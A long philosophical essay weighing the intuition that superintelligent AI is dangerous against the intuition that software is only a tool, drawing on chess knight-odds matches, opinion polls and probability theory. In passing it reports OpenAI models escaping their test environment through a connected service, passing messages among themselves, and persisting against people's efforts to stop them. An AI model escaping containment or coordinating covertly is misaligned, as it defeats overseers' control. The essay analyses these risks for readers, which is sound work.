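Huemer argues that people will probably give themselves advantages over AI that even a perfect strategy could not overcome. "Intelligence isn't magic," he writes. His example is Ted Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, who reportedly had an IQ of 167. When Huemer wrote, Kaczynski was in prison and no doubt much smarter than his guards, but that was not going to get him out. Huemer says the same would be true of Einstein or Newton. A genius would beat a guard in a fair contest of wits, but not one that starts with the genius in a cell.

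The prison works because the guards don't need anything from Kaczynski that would require opening the door. But companies build AI to use it, and an AI with no contact with the world isn't much use. OpenAI's models got out of their test environment partly through a service the company had connected to it so the models could install software. The models also passed messages to one another, like hundreds of prisoners sharing what each had learned about the locks.

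The analogy is partly right. Being clever doesn't help much against a wall with no holes, and OpenAI's account suggests that better walls and more attentive guards would have made a large difference. But Huemer assumes that people will set up these advantages and keep them, and the owner of a very capable AI has commercial reasons to give some of them up.

### A knight ahead

Huemer's other argument is about chess. Magnus Carlsen would almost certainly lose an ordinary match to AlphaZero. But if AlphaZero had to play without one of its knights, Huemer says, Carlsen would win "every time", even if the program had a trillion times the processing power. He tells readers to "ask any chess player" about this.

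Strong players have since tried it against Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara won comfortably (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin*, 2025). The developers then trained a specialised version on games in which Leela started a knight down against an engine imitating strong human play. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reported the first striking result, a heavy defeat for the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Later scores come from two discussions on a computer chess forum, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) and *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025). In the table, "3+2" means that the human gets three minutes for the game plus two seconds per move.

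| Date | Grandmaster | Time control | Human wins | Draws | Human losses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | mostly 3+2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | Leela Chess Zero |
| By November 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | 15+10 | 2 | 2 | 14 | Marcogio9 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | mostly 3+2 | 1 | 7 | 6 | Leela Chess Zero |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | 60+30 | 2 | 5 | 1 | Blass |
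| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | 3+2 | 0 | 1 | 8 | Blass |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | 3+2 | 1 | 2 | 13 | Kaufman |

Caruana was second in the world rankings at the time. Before Nakamura's match, players from the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 fast games against the same version and won none of them. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the project, guessed that Nakamura would need about ten minutes plus five seconds a move for an even match.

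Longer games help the human a lot. Benjamin, a former US champion, won his match with an hour on his clock, although Leela took only a second or two per move. After a tournament in Israel with 90 minutes per player, Kaufman estimated in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) that a player needs a rating of about 2600, the level of a strong grandmaster, to break even with an extra knight in slow chess. Carlsen's rating is about 2840, which is 240 points higher. The standard formula for the expected score of a player with a lead of d rating points, 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), gives him 80%. This rough extrapolation suggests that Carlsen would win a slow match, though not every game, and the blitz results suggest that he would lose a fast one.

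Larger handicaps have also proved less decisive than they sound. According to Kaufman in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Nakamura was surprised to lose a match 9.5 to 4.5 when Leela started without a rook, at three minutes plus two seconds a move. In the slow games in Jerusalem, masters and strong amateurs with an extra rook won 5, drew 8 and lost 18. Several grandmasters have also played Leela at three minutes plus one second a move when it gave up its queen for only a knight. Only Jeffery Xiong finished ahead, by 20 to 14, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

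Huemer was right that an extra knight is enough to win if both sides play perfectly. But people make mistakes, and a much stronger opponent can keep setting them problems until they do. In Jerusalem, nobody with an extra rook won a game while playing at below 97% accuracy, as measured by another chess engine. Huemer also expected any improvement to come from more computing power or longer training of the same kind, but it came from training Leela against an imitation of the people it would have to beat.

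Chess players learned what a knight is worth by playing other people, and in those games their judgment was reliable. It misled them badly in fast games against an opponent unlike any they had faced, and they couldn't tell this from how sure they felt. Even Nakamura, who had already lost heavily with an extra knight, expected an extra rook to help more than it did. Huemer's confidence about people's advantages over a superintelligence rests on even less experience. The chess results are a reason to distrust the word "never" when someone uses it about an opponent much more capable than any we have met, though they don't show that people's advantages would fail.

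Time may also matter outside the game. People did best against Leela when they had time to think, and OpenAI concluded from the July incident that safeguards now have to work as fast as the agents do.

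## Do the two intuitions contradict each other?

Much of the clash disappears once both claims are precise. The danger intuition is conditional: if people create beings smarter than humans, that is dangerous. It leaves open whether anyone will. The tool intuition is usually about software as people know it, which waits for someone to type something. The two collide only when a third claim joins them:

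1. Beings smarter than humans would be able to wipe out humanity.
2. Software cannot wipe out humanity.
3. Some software will be a being smarter than humans.

These three claims can't all be true, though any two can. A person can keep both intuitions by rejecting claim 3, either because they doubt that anyone will build software that clever, or because they expect very clever software to have no goals of its own and so not be a "being" in the relevant sense.

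### The risk as a product

These doubts are easier to compare as probabilities. For the kind of disaster that the danger intuition is about, the risk is:

P(built) × P(agent with goals, given built) × P(catastrophe, given both)

Here P means probability, and "built" means that someone builds a superintelligence this century. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose Anna and Ben both put the last factor at 40%, so they agree that a superintelligent agent would be extremely dangerous. Anna thinks superintelligence is 90% likely to be built, and 80% likely to be an agent if it is. Ben puts both probabilities at 10%.

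- Anna: 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 28.8%
- Ben: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.4%

Anna's total is 72 times Ben's, though they have the same danger intuition. If Anna tries to persuade Ben with gorillas and chess programs, she will be arguing for something he already believes. Evidence that superintelligence is coming would move him more. If he raised his first factor to 90%, his total would rise to 3.6%, still an eighth of hers, and the rest of the gap would come from their disagreement about agents.

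The formula also shows that each intuition is of little use in a Moorean argument. Being sure that a superintelligent agent would be dangerous is no reason to reject an argument that nobody will build one, nor is confidence in the harmlessness of today's software a reason to reject the conditional claim that such an agent would be dangerous if built.

The product leaves out disasters that don't need a superintelligent agent. In Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'*, technology columnist Jerry Hildenbrand writes that "it's all code" and that only the programmers do any thinking, which is the tool intuition. But he also thinks AI could lead humanity towards extinction, because scammers, thieves and worse can use it. These views are consistent, and they mean that someone with Ben's low total might still have reason to worry about AI.

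### Do people doubt that anyone will build it?

In her review for The Argument, Piper says she thinks most people are calmer than Yudkowsky because they don't really believe anyone can or will build a superintelligence, not because they are convinced that building one would go well. Her own position is similar. She guesses that the leading companies will produce systems that are superintelligent in some respects but not in general, so she accepts the conditional claim in the book's title but bets that its condition won't be met.

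She seems to be right that few people expect it to go well. In a December 2023 YouGov survey of Britons, 26% were comfortable with the idea of an AI more intelligent than the average human and 60% were not. In September 2026, CNN asked 1,206 American adults about the possibility that AI will one day surpass human intelligence. According to a Korean news report on the poll (Kim, 2026, *미국인 10명 중 9명 "AI, 기대보다 우려"*), 88% were concerned and 12% hopeful.

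It is harder to tell whether they doubt that it will happen. YouGov (2024), YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026) each asked roughly 1,100 American adults how likely they thought AI was to "eventually become more intelligent than people".

| Answer | March 2024 | March 2025 | March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It already is | 14% | 13% | 10% |
| Very likely | 22% | 25% | 20% |
| Somewhat likely | 22% | 22% | 24% |
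| Not very likely | 15% | 15% | 13% |
| Not likely at all | 8% | 9% | 14% |
| Not sure | 18% | 17% | 19% |

The first three rows add up to 58%, 60% and 54%, so in every year most people thought AI would probably overtake us or already had. This appears to weaken Piper's explanation. The fall in the last year is only just larger than sampling error would explain. The rise in "not likely at all" is clearer, and it came while AI was improving quickly.

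But these answers may not be about superintelligence. Anyone who says AI is already more intelligent than people must mean something much weaker than Piper does. "Eventually" also sets no date. In the 2026 survey, only 28% expected AI to be better than professionals at scientific research in ten years, and only 14% expected it to be better at running a business. The figures for AI today were 26% and 12%, so the public expects almost no change in ten years. Someone with those expectations might agree that AI will eventually be more intelligent than people without believing, in any sense that affects how they feel, that a company is about to build a superintelligence.

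In a British survey by the Center for Data Innovation (2024), 40% said they hadn't known that leading AI labs were aiming for superintelligence. Yet 47% thought AI could reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2030s, down from 49% a year earlier.

The wording of the question matters more than any of these trends. An October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults reversed the question, and Android Central reports that 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI "will never surpass human intelligence". In the same poll, 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans couldn't control it. Since the two figures add up to 124%, at least 24% of respondents called both likely. Someone could consistently believe both, for instance by expecting vast numbers of AIs that are each only as clever as a person, but it seems more likely that some people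 agreed with whatever statement they saw.

The polls therefore partly support Piper. People who say that AI will surpass us often seem to have in mind something distant or modest. But if disbelief keeps people calm, concern should fall as disbelief grows, and the share worried that AI will end the human race rose from 37% to 45% between the 2025 and 2026 YouGov surveys. National totals can't show whether the people who doubt superintelligence are the ones who aren't worried. "Calm" also no longer describes the public well, since 73% told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, that they were concerned about a threat to human survival.

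### Where sceptics leave the argument

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne analyse a case for doom with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Sceptics who seem to agree often reject different premises.

Piper rejects the first when she bets against superintelligence. Kevin Kelly rejects it too, since he thinks "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that AI might not need to be superintelligent to be extremely powerful. Millions of AIs with roughly human abilities, running much of the economy and many weapons systems, could also come into conflict with us. They add that the usual reasons for expecting progress to stall, such as a shortage of human text to train on, apply more to the next few decades than to the next few thousand years, the period they consider. Someone who says nobody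 will build superintelligence may only mean that nobody will build it soon.

A person could also reject the first premise because they expect humanity to ban the research. This takes the danger intuition for granted, since governments would have little other reason to impose such a ban. A ban has some public support. Over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI in a poll reported by Mousicos (2026) in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say a ban would be difficult because AI development is a race, in which a developer who stops gives up the rewards while its rivals go on creating the risk. They think accidents could change this if the accidents were large enough, clearly the fault of an AI, and hard to blame on something engineers could easily fix.

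Andreessen and Kaplan reject the second premise because they think AI has no goals that could set it against us. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly rely on people keeping control. Huemer makes both arguments. A commentator in GZERO Media's *Will Superintelligent Machines Take Over* rejects both premises, saying that a desire to rule over humans "doesn't exist in tools" and that engineers have no way to build a machine that has one.

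The view that AI will be extremely powerful but remain a tool doesn't fit easily into any of the four survival stories, in which scientific barriers, a ban, AI's goals or human oversight saves us. A system with no goals might count as one whose goals don't lead it to destroy us. But Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also count a terrorist group's use of AI as a way for humanity to perish, so someone who holds this view still has to explain who will stop people from using AI to kill everyone.

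Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne estimate the overall risk by taking the four stories in order and asking how likely each is to save us if all the earlier ones have failed. They compare this to being stranded on an island that two companies might send boats to. To work out your chance of rescue, you need to know how likely the second company is to send a boat if the first doesn't. They conclude that an optimist would need unreasonable confidence to rule out any significant risk.

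That may be too strong. If each of the four stories had a 68% chance of working after the others had failed, the risk would be about 0.32^4, or 1%. A 68% chance doesn't sound unreasonable, but it is demanding given that the other stories have already failed. Oversight, for example, would need a 68% chance of reliably catching and disabling extremely powerful systems whose goals have already turned out to be dangerous. Confidence that today's software does what we tell it doesn't help much in estimating that chance.

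### Could software be that kind of being?

Two people can agree that someone will build a superintelligence, and that a superintelligent agent would be dangerous, but disagree about whether software could be such an agent. In that case, the tool intuition contradicts the danger intuition as applied to AI, provided the tool intuition is about all possible software and not just the software we have. Gallup (2026) found that Americans still think AI performs worse than people on every task the survey asked about in both 2023 and 2026. Many of them may well have formed the tool intuition by thinking about a rather limited product.

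The polls don't measure this disagreement well. The nearest question in the 2026 YouGov survey is about consciousness: 40% thought that some AI systems had developed it or would, 33% thought they wouldn't, and 27% weren't sure. But an AI could plan against us without being conscious, so the relevant question is how it would behave.

Saying "it's all code" doesn't answer that question, because knowing what something is made of rarely tells you what it will do. A brain is made of cells, but no description of a single cell would reveal that a person is hungry. Andreessen would reply that evolution gave animals their drives and nothing similar has happened to computers. This is a better argument, but it depends on what training does to a system, which researchers can study.

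One useful observation would be whether a system keeps pursuing something when obstacles appear and when people try to stop it. OpenAI's models did some of this in the Hugging Face incident. That is strong evidence against the idea that software only sits and waits, but weaker evidence that software can have lasting goals of its own, because behaviour within one set of tests doesn't show that a system carries an aim from one task to the next. Researchers could test for that by giving a system unrelated jobs and checking whether it uses them to advance the same unassigned purpose.

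Knowing whether great ability can exist without agency would also help, and Piper thinks most of the intelligent disagreement is about this question. The tool view will look more plausible if developers keep making systems more capable while leaving them passive, and less plausible if only systems that make and defend long plans can do the hardest research.

Piper reports that companies were spending billions of dollars to improve their AI agents, which were not yet very good at running Twitter accounts or vending machines. This spending makes it more likely that the first superintelligence will be an agent, so it should raise Ben's second factor even if he is right that a purely passive superintelligence is possible.

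Other observations are weaker evidence. A chatbot's statement that it wants to be free does little to show that it has a goal, since it learned from text by people who want things. A long record of harmless programs is also weak evidence that no program could be dangerous, because almost none of those programs could plan. One clear case of software pursuing its own lasting goals would refute the claim that software can't do this, but however many obedient systems we observed, they would only make such a case look less likely.

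## Can a prediction about AI be a Moorean fact?

Moore could dismiss an argument against the reality of time because he knew the order of his meals better than he knew the argument's premises. The philosopher David Lewis called such beliefs Moorean facts, things "we know better than we know the premises of any philosophical argument" against them. His example was that we know a lot. David Armstrong, another philosopher, added the example that things move. He thought Zeno's arguments to the contrary should persuade nobody, even if they are still not fully understood after 2,500 years.

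If either intuition about AI were a Moorean fact, people who hold it could safely ignore many philosophical arguments against it. But both are partly predictions, one about beings nobody has yet created and the other about everything software will ever be able to do. Moore's examples were about his own hands, pencil and breakfast, which he could see or remember.

### Any argument, or any argument so far?

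Thomas Kelly points out in *Faits mooréens et révision des croyances, ou le sceptique peut-il gagner ?* (a French translation of his 2005 paper "Moorean Facts and Belief Revision") that Lewis's definition can be read in two ways. On the weak reading, we know a Moorean fact better than the premises of any argument offered against it so far, though a new argument might change that. On the strong reading, we know it better than the premises of any argument that anyone will ever offer against it.

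Kelly thinks people who appeal to Moorean facts usually mean the strong reading. He takes them to be predicting that no convincing argument against the fact will turn up, and also adopting a policy of judging every argument against it to be bad.

Holding on to a Moorean fact when we can't find the mistake in an argument against it sounds dogmatic, but the policy has some merit. Either the argument has no mistake or it has one we aren't clever enough to see, and betting on the second explanation is at least modest. Having a policy also guards against temptation. A driver who has decided never to have a second drink doesn't need to think clearly about it after the first. Similarly, someone who knows how ingenious sceptics are may decide in advance not to be persuaded by them.

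To decide which beliefs deserve this protection, Kelly prefers a rule that covers all beliefs: never give up a belief because of an argument if you know the belief better than at least one of the argument's premises. This is simpler than treating Moorean facts as a special class, exempt from the ordinary rules. Under Kelly's rule, Moorean facts are just the beliefs we know best, better than any philosophical premise.

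The strong reading is a demanding standard for a claim about AI. In 2015, for example, someone might reasonably have thought that no argument yet offered was as strong as the tool intuition. To call that intuition a Moorean fact in the strong sense, they would also have had to discount arguments based on systems that nobody had built.

### Can we know something without knowing how?

Moore belongs to a tradition that runs from Thomas Reid in the 18th century to Roderick Chisholm in the 20th. According to Lemos, in *Two Criticisms of the Commonsense Tradition*, a common-sense belief is one that almost everyone holds deeply, or one that almost everyone has about themselves, such as "I have a body". The tradition holds that we know many of these things and may use them to test philosophical theories. It doesn't claim that we know them because they are widely believed, just as an act isn't wrong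 because almost everyone condemns it. Lemos is as entitled to rely on his belief that he lives in Virginia as on any belief that everyone shares. So an intuition about AI wouldn't need to be popular to be used to test a theory, but people who rely on it would need to know that it is true.

People who find the danger of AI obvious might know that it is dangerous without knowing how they know. At one stage Moore thought he knew directly that his pencil existed, and later he thought the knowledge had to rest on an inference. He was wrong at one of those times about how he knew, but Lemos thinks he knew about the pencil all along. Something must still make the belief knowledge, and Lemos suggests that it is a reliable ability, such as perception or memory. We have been checking our eyes and memories against the world all our lives, but it is hard to say what ability would let us reliably predict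 how a superintelligence would behave, or what software will never do.

Ludwig Wittgenstein agreed with Moore that we don't doubt such things, but denied that we know them. In notes published as *On Certainty*, he wrote that they "stand fast" for us, like the hinges that must stay put if a door is to turn. On one interpretation, which Lemos takes from Duncan Pritchard, these propositions lie outside rational assessment, so we can neither rationally doubt them nor rationally believe them. Lemos replies that a person can know that Aristotle died in 322 BC, which is true only if the earth has existed for many years. It would be odd to know when Aristotle died but not know that the earth has existed for many years.

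Even if Wittgenstein's view were right, it wouldn't help either side much. Programmers do take something like the tool intuition for granted in everyday work, since they rarely wonder whether a program is hiding its bugs. But developers such as OpenAI now monitor their models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, so they evidently treat it as an open question whether a model is hiding something. People can doubt either intuition and still study AI, whereas they couldn't study history if they doubted that the earth had a past. A belief beyond rational assessment would also be useless in a Moorean shift, which requires one claim to be more believable than another.

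### Observation outranks common sense

Lycan holds that careful empirical investigation can overturn common sense but philosophical premises alone cannot. For example, a granite boulder seems completely solid, but physics has shown that it is almost entirely empty space.

McPherson (2009), in *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism*, imagines someone resisting the discovery that bricks contain empty space. They rap their knuckles on a brick, announce that there is no empty space in it, and conclude that physics is mistaken. This argument has the same form as Moore's, but it plainly fails. Yet McPherson thinks that before modern physics, the same rap on the brick might have been a perfectly good answer to a flimsy metaphysical argument that bricks aren't solid. The strength of a Moorean premise therefore depends on the evidence or argument it is used against.

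Why should science have this power if philosophy doesn't? Kelly (2008), in *Common Sense as Evidence*, answers that a scientific theory can make a surprising prediction that turns out to be true. Suppose you give a strange theory a chance of 1 in 1,000. It predicts something that is certain to happen if the theory is true, and that has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening otherwise. If it happens, your probability for the theory should rise to:

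0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001) = 91%

Anyone can check whether the prediction came true, even someone who had no sympathy for the theory beforehand. Kelly sees no comparable test in speculative metaphysics. Some philosophers hold that chairs don't exist, but a shortage of seats would not confirm their theory.

Observation can test both intuitions about AI. The Hugging Face incident should have surprised anyone who thought software could only be passive, and a series of extremely capable but passive systems would surprise those who think advanced AI is obviously dangerous. Lycan's defence of common sense therefore doesn't protect either side from opponents who cite such evidence.

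### Can philosophy overturn common sense by itself?

Rinard thinks Lycan's limit is in the wrong place, and special relativity is only one of her examples. She argues that observations alone hardly ever contradict common sense, because some other theory will fit both. So whenever science overturns common sense, it relies on a philosophical principle for choosing between theories, and other philosophical premises might be just as strong.

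One might object that relativity overturned nothing as basic as "I have hands". Rinard responds with a story in which doctors can cure cancer with a drug made from real human hands, and you volunteer yours. Surgeons put you to sleep and replace your hands with artificial ones that look and feel the same. When you wake up, you should believe that you no longer have real hands. But everything you see also fits the theory that the surgeons lied and never operated, so to reject it you need an assumption about which explanation your evidence supports.

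I think the best reply is that this assumption is itself common sense. People believed reliable witnesses, rather than suspecting a pointless conspiracy, long before there were philosophers. You also have new evidence, namely what the doctors told you. The story then shows that common sense and new evidence can together defeat a common-sense belief, which Lycan never denied.

This reply doesn't cover Rinard's mathematical example. It seems obvious that there are more positive whole numbers than positive even numbers. But you can pair 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on, with nothing left over in either set, and on reflection that is a good reason, which doesn't depend on observation, to say that the two sets are the same size. A claim that at first seems much better known than a principle it conflicts with can stop seeming so once we understand the principle.

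She is right about that, and it matters for AI. The premise that almost any goal gives a system a reason to preserve itself sounds at first like a philosopher's invention. It may seem more or less believable after an hour's thought, and it is fair to compare it with an intuition only after thinking it through.

### Can you declare a fact to be Moorean?

Kelly also objects to the sceptic's method, which lets one general principle overrule any number of judgments about particular cases. But philosophers usually drop a principle when they find a convincing counterexample.

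Pickavance (2011), in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, replies that general claims can be Moorean facts too. Most admirers of Moore would happily include "no proposition is both true and not true at the same time". But if calling something a Moorean fact means adopting a policy and making a prediction, a sceptic can give some strict principle about knowledge the same status just by resolving to reject every argument against it and predicting that none will succeed.

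If that were enough, each side of the AI debate could make its intuition a Moorean fact by announcing that it was one. But on the account Kelly prefers, a belief's position depends on how well we know it. Adopting the policy doesn't raise that position, and is reasonable only if the position is already high. Pickavance seems to accept something close to this in the end, since he expects sceptics almost always to lose because their principles are less plausible than "I know that I have hands".

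His point about general claims still stands, so the two intuitions about AI aren't ruled out just because they are general. Rinard also warns that many particular judgments are no better than one if they share a mistake. A gambler may judge on a hundred occasions that tails is due after a run of heads, and should give up all hundred judgments on learning that the tosses are independent.

### Four claims compared

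Lycan offers seven marks of a common-sense proposition and describes them as deliberately conservative. Several apply to what he calls the proposition's weak generalisation, a general statement that it is an instance of. For example, the weak generalisation of "I had breakfast before lunch" is "some things happen before other things do".

The generalisation has to keep whatever is in dispute, or the test becomes too easy. For example, everyone agrees that some things are dangerous, but we can't infer from this whether smarter beings are. For the sunrise, a suitable generalisation is "some things that have always happened will happen again". The two claims about AI are already general, so the test in the table uses them unchanged.

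| Lycan's mark | I have hands | The sun will rise tomorrow | Creating smarter beings is dangerous | Software cannot wipe out humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone noted it at a particular place and time | Yes | No | No | No |
| Almost everyone would agree with the generalisation | Yes | Yes | Perhaps a large majority | No |
| It uses no technical or stretched concepts | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful |
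| Everyone accepts some instance of it, whatever they say | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The generalisation is too obvious to mention | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Denying it would suggest abnormality, not a mistake | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| People go on believing it despite convincing indirect evidence against it | Yes | Probably | Some would | Some would |

The danger intuition does better than the tool intuition on the second mark, because large majorities of Americans told CNN and Quinnipiac that they were concerned about AI surpassing human intelligence or threatening human survival.

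On the third mark, "smarter" and "beings" are everyday words, but people disagree about whether they apply literally to machines. "Software" is an everyday word too, though someone who learned the word from using spreadsheets may not know whether it covers a system shaped by training.

The two claims about AI most clearly fail the fifth and sixth marks. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote a book arguing that advanced AI is dangerous, and Andreessen wrote an essay denying it, but nobody needs to write a book arguing that people have hands. We would worry about a neighbour who sincerely denied having hands, whereas the people who deny either claim about AI include professors of computer science.

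Passing the last mark counts for little. McPherson describes a believer in astrology so confident that no new information would change his mind, but his confidence does not support astrology. Lycan admits that even "I know I have hands" does badly on this mark, because some people are drawn to scepticism. He still counts it as common sense because it passes the other six.

### What the sunrise has that AI lacks

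The prediction that the sun will rise tomorrow fails only the first mark. If that mark were essential, no prediction could be common sense as Lycan defines it. But Lewis's definition doesn't mention time, and it is hard to think of a philosophical premise that we know better than this prediction. David Hume argued that past experience gives us no rational ground for such expectations. Armstrong thought it was a Moorean fact that reasoning from experience is rational, and that Hume's argument therefore could not show otherwise.

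A Moorean fact also doesn't have to be certain. Rinard discusses someone who thinks he is justified in being certain that the sun will rise, until a philosopher describes possible worlds in which one day it doesn't. Most philosophers would tell him to give up the claim to certainty but keep the belief. Lewis's definition only requires that he know it better than the premises of the argument against it.

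We know so well that the sun will rise tomorrow partly because it always has. Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a rule for someone who knows only that record. If something has happened on all of n occasions, the probability that it will happen next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 10,000 mornings, or about 27 years, the rule gives a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that the sun won't rise the next day. Laplace knew this was far too high for anyone who understands the motions of the earth and sun. We have both a long record and a good theory that explains it.

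Humans have never created beings smarter than themselves, so n is zero. The rule then gives one half, which reflects only the absence of evidence. The danger intuition has to rest on related cases, such as gorillas and children, but the weaker party didn't build the stronger one in any of them.

The tool intuition's long record of harmless programs is not much more help, since almost none of them could plan. Ten thousand safe crossings on foot are little evidence that a bridge will hold a lorry. Any record of this kind is also biased, because however great the risk was, people can only check the record if humanity has survived.

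McPherson mentions that a belief can also draw support from how much else we would have to change if we gave it up. If we stopped expecting the sun to rise, we would have to abandon astronomy and probably most of our other expectations. But few of our other beliefs depend on either intuition about AI. Someone could decide that software might one day wipe out humanity and still expect their word processor to work as it did yesterday. They could also decide that creating smarter beings is safe without revising anything they know about gorillas.

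### A conditional and an impossibility

Some general truths are contingent, meaning they could have been false. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can know such truths immediately, that is, without inferring them from something else. Lemos notes that James Van Cleve says no, while others are more hopeful. If Van Cleve is right, we could know either claim about AI only as the conclusion of an argument, not as an intuition. The problem doesn't arise for "No proposition is both true and not true" because it could not have been false.

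Even if such knowledge is possible, the claim of impossibility is harder to know than the other claim, because it covers every case and one exception refutes it. We do know some claims like this. For example, we know without further evidence that a teaspoon cannot wipe out humanity, because a teaspoon can do only a few things and we know what they are. But we don't know everything that software can do, and the list has been growing quickly.

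"Creating smarter beings is dangerous" is a much weaker claim than "software could never wipe us out", since something can be dangerous even if it will probably go well. Someone who admits to having no idea how a far more capable being would treat us is already partway to calling its creation dangerous, while someone who admits to having no idea what future software will be able to do can no longer claim that it could never wipe us out.

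Ignorance alone doesn't make something dangerous. You don't know what is in a stranger's suitcase, but it is usually clothes. The danger intuition also requires that the other being have the power to hurt us and some chance of using it. Still, the conditional is easier to know than the impossibility, unless we take "dangerous" to mean that everyone will die.

### What can an intuition do without Moorean status?

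An intuition can have some weight without being a Moorean fact. McPherson treats confidence as indirect evidence. If you generally judge evidence well, feeling sure suggests that you have good grounds, even if you can't list them. He compares this with two friends who work out their shares of a restaurant bill and get different answers. If both know that one of them is much better at sums, they can reasonably accept that friend's answer without finding the other's mistake. The weight of an intuition about AI therefore depends partly on how well the person who has it judges such things.

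McPherson's own subject is ethics. Error theorists say that nothing is really right or wrong, and he doubts that we can refute them just by pointing out that torturing children for fun is wrong. But he allows that this kind of reply may be enough against a fairly weak argument.

The same goes for AI. Suppose a stranger offers a quick proof that humanity is doomed, or that it is perfectly safe, and one of the premises is a guess. Someone with a contrary intuition can reasonably stay unconvinced and suspect the guess, even if they can't show what is wrong with it. This follows from Kelly's rule about knowing one claim better than another, which applies even to beliefs that are well short of certain.

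An intuition of this kind does not justify rejecting every future argument. Suppose Clara is 80% sure that software cannot wipe out humanity, which is odds of 4 to 1. She then learns something that is three times as likely if she is wrong as if she is right. Her odds should fall to 4 to 3, or 57%. A second, independent discovery of the same strength should lower them to 4 to 9, or 31%, so Clara has to keep track of such evidence. Moore could ignore it, because someone who was a million to one sure of having hands would still have odds of more than 100,000 to 1 after two equally strong pieces of evidence.

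She should also avoid counting the same belief twice. If software seems harmless to her only because she assumes it has no goals, her intuition is not a separate reason to reject an argument that software could have goals.

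## When each side can reject the other's argument, what breaks the tie?

Someone who finds both intuitions compelling can calculate how much confidence to give up before deciding which claim to trust less. The calculation uses a probability-logic theorem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits to Suppes and Adams. If a claim's uncertainty is defined as one minus its probability, then the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion can't exceed the sum of the premises' uncertainties.

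*The Logic of Uncertainty* (Edgington, 1995) illustrates this with a matchbox one unit long and two broken matches, 0.9 and 0.8 long. End to end, the matches measure 1.7, so to fit lengthwise in the box they must overlap by at least 0.7. In the same way, someone who gives two claims probabilities of 90% and 80% must think it at least 70% likely that both are true.

### How much confidence has to go?

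Suppose Dora believes three things, with these probabilities:

1. Danger claim: a superintelligence would be able to wipe out humanity (0.90).
2. Tool claim: no software could wipe out humanity (0.85).
3. Linking claim: a superintelligence would be software (0.95).

The danger claim restates the danger intuition as a claim about ability so that it can conflict with the tool intuition. If a superintelligence is possible, the three claims can't all be true. None of them implies that anyone will build a superintelligence.

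If the danger claim and the tool claim are both true, a superintelligence would not be software. By the matchbox reasoning, Dora must think it at least 75% likely that both are true, so she can give at most 25% to the linking claim, that a superintelligence would be software. She gives it 95%, which is 70 percentage points too high.

The reasoning works for any number of claims that can't all be true. All but the last entail that the last is false, and the uncertainty of "the last is false" is simply the last claim's probability. So:

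p(last) ≤ (1 − p1) + (1 − p2) + … , with one term for each of the other claims

The probabilities of n claims can therefore add up to at most n − 1. Dora has three claims, so her maximum is 2, but her probabilities add up to 2.70.

She can lose the extra 0.70 in many ways:

| Claim | At first | Danger gives way | Tool gives way | Link gives way | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
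| Tool | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Link | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Total | 2.70 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.90 |

The last column assumes that Dora treated the claims as independent before she noticed the conflict. Her figures then implied a probability of 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.95, or about 73%, that all three were true. She now rules that out and scales up the remaining 27% to 100%. Her confidence falls most in the claim she was least sure of.

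That doesn't help settle the dispute, though it sounds fair, because each side ends up with a weaker form of the opinion it started with. Someone who started at 0.85 for danger and 0.90 for the tool claim would end with 0.45 and 0.63, the reverse of Dora's result.

We shouldn't take the exact numbers too seriously. Edgington regards precise degrees of belief as a useful idealisation and trusts only results that don't depend on small differences. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* raises the deeper worry that our uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness. In its example, you know that at least one side of a die has a star and at most four do. You can be 1/6 confident of rolling a star, but the chance could be as high as 4/6. The constraint still applies to cautious figures, though. If the lowest probabilities Dora would defend are 0.75, 0.70 and 0.85, they add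 up to 2.30, and she still has to give something up.

Few people in the dispute would give up the linking claim, because all the AI we have is software. That leaves a plausibility comparison between the danger claim and the tool claim, and there are five obvious ways to make it without relying on how sure either side feels:

- Which claim is closer to cases people have observed?
- Which is more modest?
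- Which kind of intuition has the better record?
- Which is easier to debunk?
- Which can survive the discovery that equally informed people disagree?

### Ants, large mammals and bugs

Huemer complains in his Fake Nous essay that Yudkowsky predicts a hostile AI by theorising about intelligence, and he looks at observed examples instead. He points to humans, who are vastly smarter than ants and have not tried to exterminate them, and to people with high IQs, who are less likely than others to want to hurt anyone. Huemer concedes that human tribes have often killed or enslaved other tribes, and that we know of only one highly intelligent species.

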